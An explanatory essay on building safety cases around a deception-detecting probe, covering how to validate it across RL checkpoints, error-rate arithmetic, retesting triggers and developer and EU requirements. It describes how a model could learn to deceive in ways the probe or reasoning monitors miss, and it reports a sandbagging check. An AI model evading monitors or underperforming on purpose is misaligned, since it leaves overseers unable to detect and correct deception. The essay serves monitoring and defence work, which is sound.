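*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as a step-by-step argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives a similar definition and notes that safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 shows one way a developer can structure a safety argument. Its three main claims concern prior expectations about the model, the results of the alignment assessment, and the model's inability to undermine that assessment. The first claim is based partly on experience with earlier models, so the argument already uses evidence from models other than the one under review.

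A mechanistic finding can enter such an argument in the same way. Suppose researchers validated a deception probe at checkpoint A, before RL, and the developer wants to use it on checkpoint B, the released model. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. At checkpoint A, the probe flagged 90 per cent of deceptive answers and 1 per cent of honest ones.
2. Whatever the probe reads at A plays the same part in deception at B, and the old threshold still fits.
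3. The test examples resemble the situations in which people will use B.
4. The probe will therefore flag about 90 per cent of B's deceptive answers.
5. Reviewers will stop flagged answers before they cause harm.
6. Deceptive answers from B will therefore seldom cause harm.

"This probe detects deception" is a fact about the probe and checkpoint A together, but it sounds like a fact about the probe alone, so the second premise is easy to leave out. The premise could be false even if the old mechanism survives intact, because RL might add a second way of deceiving that the probe can't detect.

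### Tests that support the step from A to B

The possible tests differ greatly in strength. From weakest to strongest, a reasonable order is:

1. B's weights came from A's, and training changed them little. This is a reason to try the old probe but not evidence that it works.
2. A and B have similar activations on the same text. Most of the residual stream probably kept its format, but the one direction that matters may have changed.
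3. The probe, with its old threshold, still separates deceptive answers from honest ones when B reads the original examples. The information is still there, but B may deceive in ways that the examples don't cover.
4. The probe separates deceptive and honest answers that B wrote itself, including during long reasoning and tool use. This gives the error rates that the argument needs.
5. Adding or removing the probe's direction changes how often B deceives, as it did in A, and random directions do not. This is evidence that B's deception still depends on what the probe reads, which makes the measured error rates more likely to hold in new situations.
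6. A separate team prompts or trains versions of B to deceive in ways that the probe's builders don't know about, and the probe still catches them.

A developer should have results from at least the fourth test before it relies on the probe, and from the last two if the probe is an important safeguard. A probe that passes the fourth test but fails the fifth may be detecting something that only correlates with deception, such as hesitant wording, and further training could easily remove that correlation.

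The hardest part is finding deceptive answers to test on. Researchers can tell B to lie, but a model that lies on instruction may use a different mechanism from one that deceives without being told to. The sixth test has a related problem, because training B to deceive creates a new checkpoint, whose deception may work differently from any deception in B.

### An example with error rates

Suppose the model gives a million answers a day and 1,000 of them are deceptive. Before RL, the probe flags 90 per cent of the deceptive answers and 1 per cent of the honest ones. After RL, the same probe with the same threshold flags 60 per cent of the deceptive answers and 3 per cent of the honest ones.

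The last two columns show what happens if the developer changes the threshold after RL. They assume that the probe's scores for honest and deceptive answers follow bell curves of equal width:

| | Before RL | After RL, old threshold | After RL, higher threshold | After RL, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers flagged | 90% | 60% | 42% | 90% |
| Honest answers flagged | 1% | 3% | 1% | 20% |
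| Deceptive answers missed per day | 100 | 400 | 580 | 100 |
| False alarms per day | About 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 10,000 | About 200,000 |

The probe misses four times as many deceptions, but its overall accuracy falls only from 99 to 97 per cent because nearly all the answers are honest. A developer that checked only overall accuracy could conclude that the probe still worked.

A new threshold can restore the old detection rate or the old false alarm rate, but not both, because RL has brought the scores for honest and deceptive answers closer together. If RL had only scaled or shifted all the scores, a new threshold would have restored both rates. Here the developer would have to train a new probe on B or find another safeguard.

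RL may also change how often the model deceives. If deceptive answers double to 2,000 a day, the probe with its old threshold misses 800 of them, eight times as many as before RL. An argument about harm therefore needs a new estimate of that rate as well as new error rates for the probe.

The test set must be large enough to reveal such a decline. With ten deceptive answers from B, a probe that catches only 60 per cent of them on average would still flag eight or more about 17 per cent of the time. With 100 answers, the same probe would almost never flag 80 or more.

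### When to repeat the tests

Any change to the weights can invalidate the second premise, and a change in how people use the model can invalidate the third. The numbers in the last column refer to the six tests above:

| Event | Why it matters | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New SFT, preference training or RL | The mechanism, its triggers or its strength may change | 3 and 4, plus 5 if the training concerns honesty |
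| A set number of updates within a long RL run | Small changes can add up | 3 each time, and 4 less often |
| A reward that penalises whatever the probe flags | The model may learn to evade the probe and still deceive | 4, 5 and 6 |
| Merging models or storing weights at lower precision | The weights change without further training | 3 and 4 |
| Distillation into a model with a different base | The new model doesn't inherit A's weights | All, probably with a new probe |
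| New tools, longer tasks or different users | The old examples may no longer resemble real use | 4 |
| An unexplained change in how often the probe raises an alarm | The model or its use may have drifted | 3, then 4 |

For long RL runs, updates are a better guide than GPU-hours.

Rewards that depend on the probe deserve the most caution. If training punishes flagged answers, the model can improve its score either by becoming honest or by deceiving in ways the probe doesn't detect. The probe flags fewer answers in both cases. Written reasoning carries the same risk. OpenAI's training guidelines recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitors that read it, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

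Developers already have a practical need for repeated tests. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes activation classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it writes, including during RL. The classifiers pass possible problems to more sophisticated automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the whole monitoring system adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute being monitored.

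The model changes while these classifiers are in use, and OpenAI does not say in that post how often it retests them. A weakened classifier could undermine the whole system, because the investigators may never see the problems it misses. Suppose the investigators recognise 95 per cent of the problems that reach them. If the classifiers catch 90 per cent of all problems, the system finds about 86 per cent. If they catch only 60 per cent, the system finds 57 per cent, and even perfect investigators could raise that only to 60 per cent.

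### What developers now require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for any model that reached its Critical capability threshold, whether or not the company planned to deploy it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run.

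OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because it doubts that arguments about AI models can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise when they are being tested, with thresholds that block further progress. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover RL training but not deployment.

Under such a rule, a developer has to make an argument about the current RL checkpoint before continuing training. Evidence from the base model or an earlier RL checkpoint would need the same kind of support as the step from A to B.

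OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now needs one safety review to move from research to internal deployment and another for external deployment. The company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists three main methods: fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits.

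System cards also include some evidence from before the final checkpoint. Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. It randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability evaluations of the final model, a version trained only to be helpful, and two partly trained snapshots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the transcripts, and a researcher reviewed the suspicious ones. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this description in *Claude Opus 4.6*.

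Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging. If the grader missed nothing, the rate across the mixture of snapshots is below about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The upper limit for any one snapshot is higher, because each supplied only part of the sample. The check also measured behaviour, so it doesn't show whether a probe or circuit carried over between snapshots.

### What EU rules require after a model changes

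Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help them meet their duties under the AI Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to providers of models with systemic risk. Signatories recognise that model evaluations are integral "along the entire model lifecycle" and that they need to keep assessing whether their safeguards work. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the chapter requires a full risk management process before major deployment decisions, such as a release or a significant update.

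The duty to keep assessing safeguards is more relevant here. It gives a developer that uses a probe as a safeguard a reason to retest the probe after further RL, even if the developer considers the update too small to need a full new risk assessment.

Another company may also modify the model. If fine-tuning makes that company the provider of the modified version, the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* (2025) limits its transparency commitments to the modification. This limit doesn't establish that the original safety evidence still applies. A small fine-tuning run may need only a short description but still break a probe that the original developer validated. To retest the probe, the new provider would need the probe, its threshold and the original test examples.

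Developers have started writing these duties into their policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessments to covered models deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal models that might circumvent oversight. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports for its most capable models. OpenAI must also revise a report if post-training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase risk.

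A trigger based on capabilities could miss the failure in the worked example. RL might leave a model's scores on dangerous-capability tests unchanged but cut the probe's detection rate from 90 to 60 per cent. A developer that relies on the probe would need a separate trigger for changes in the probe's error rates.
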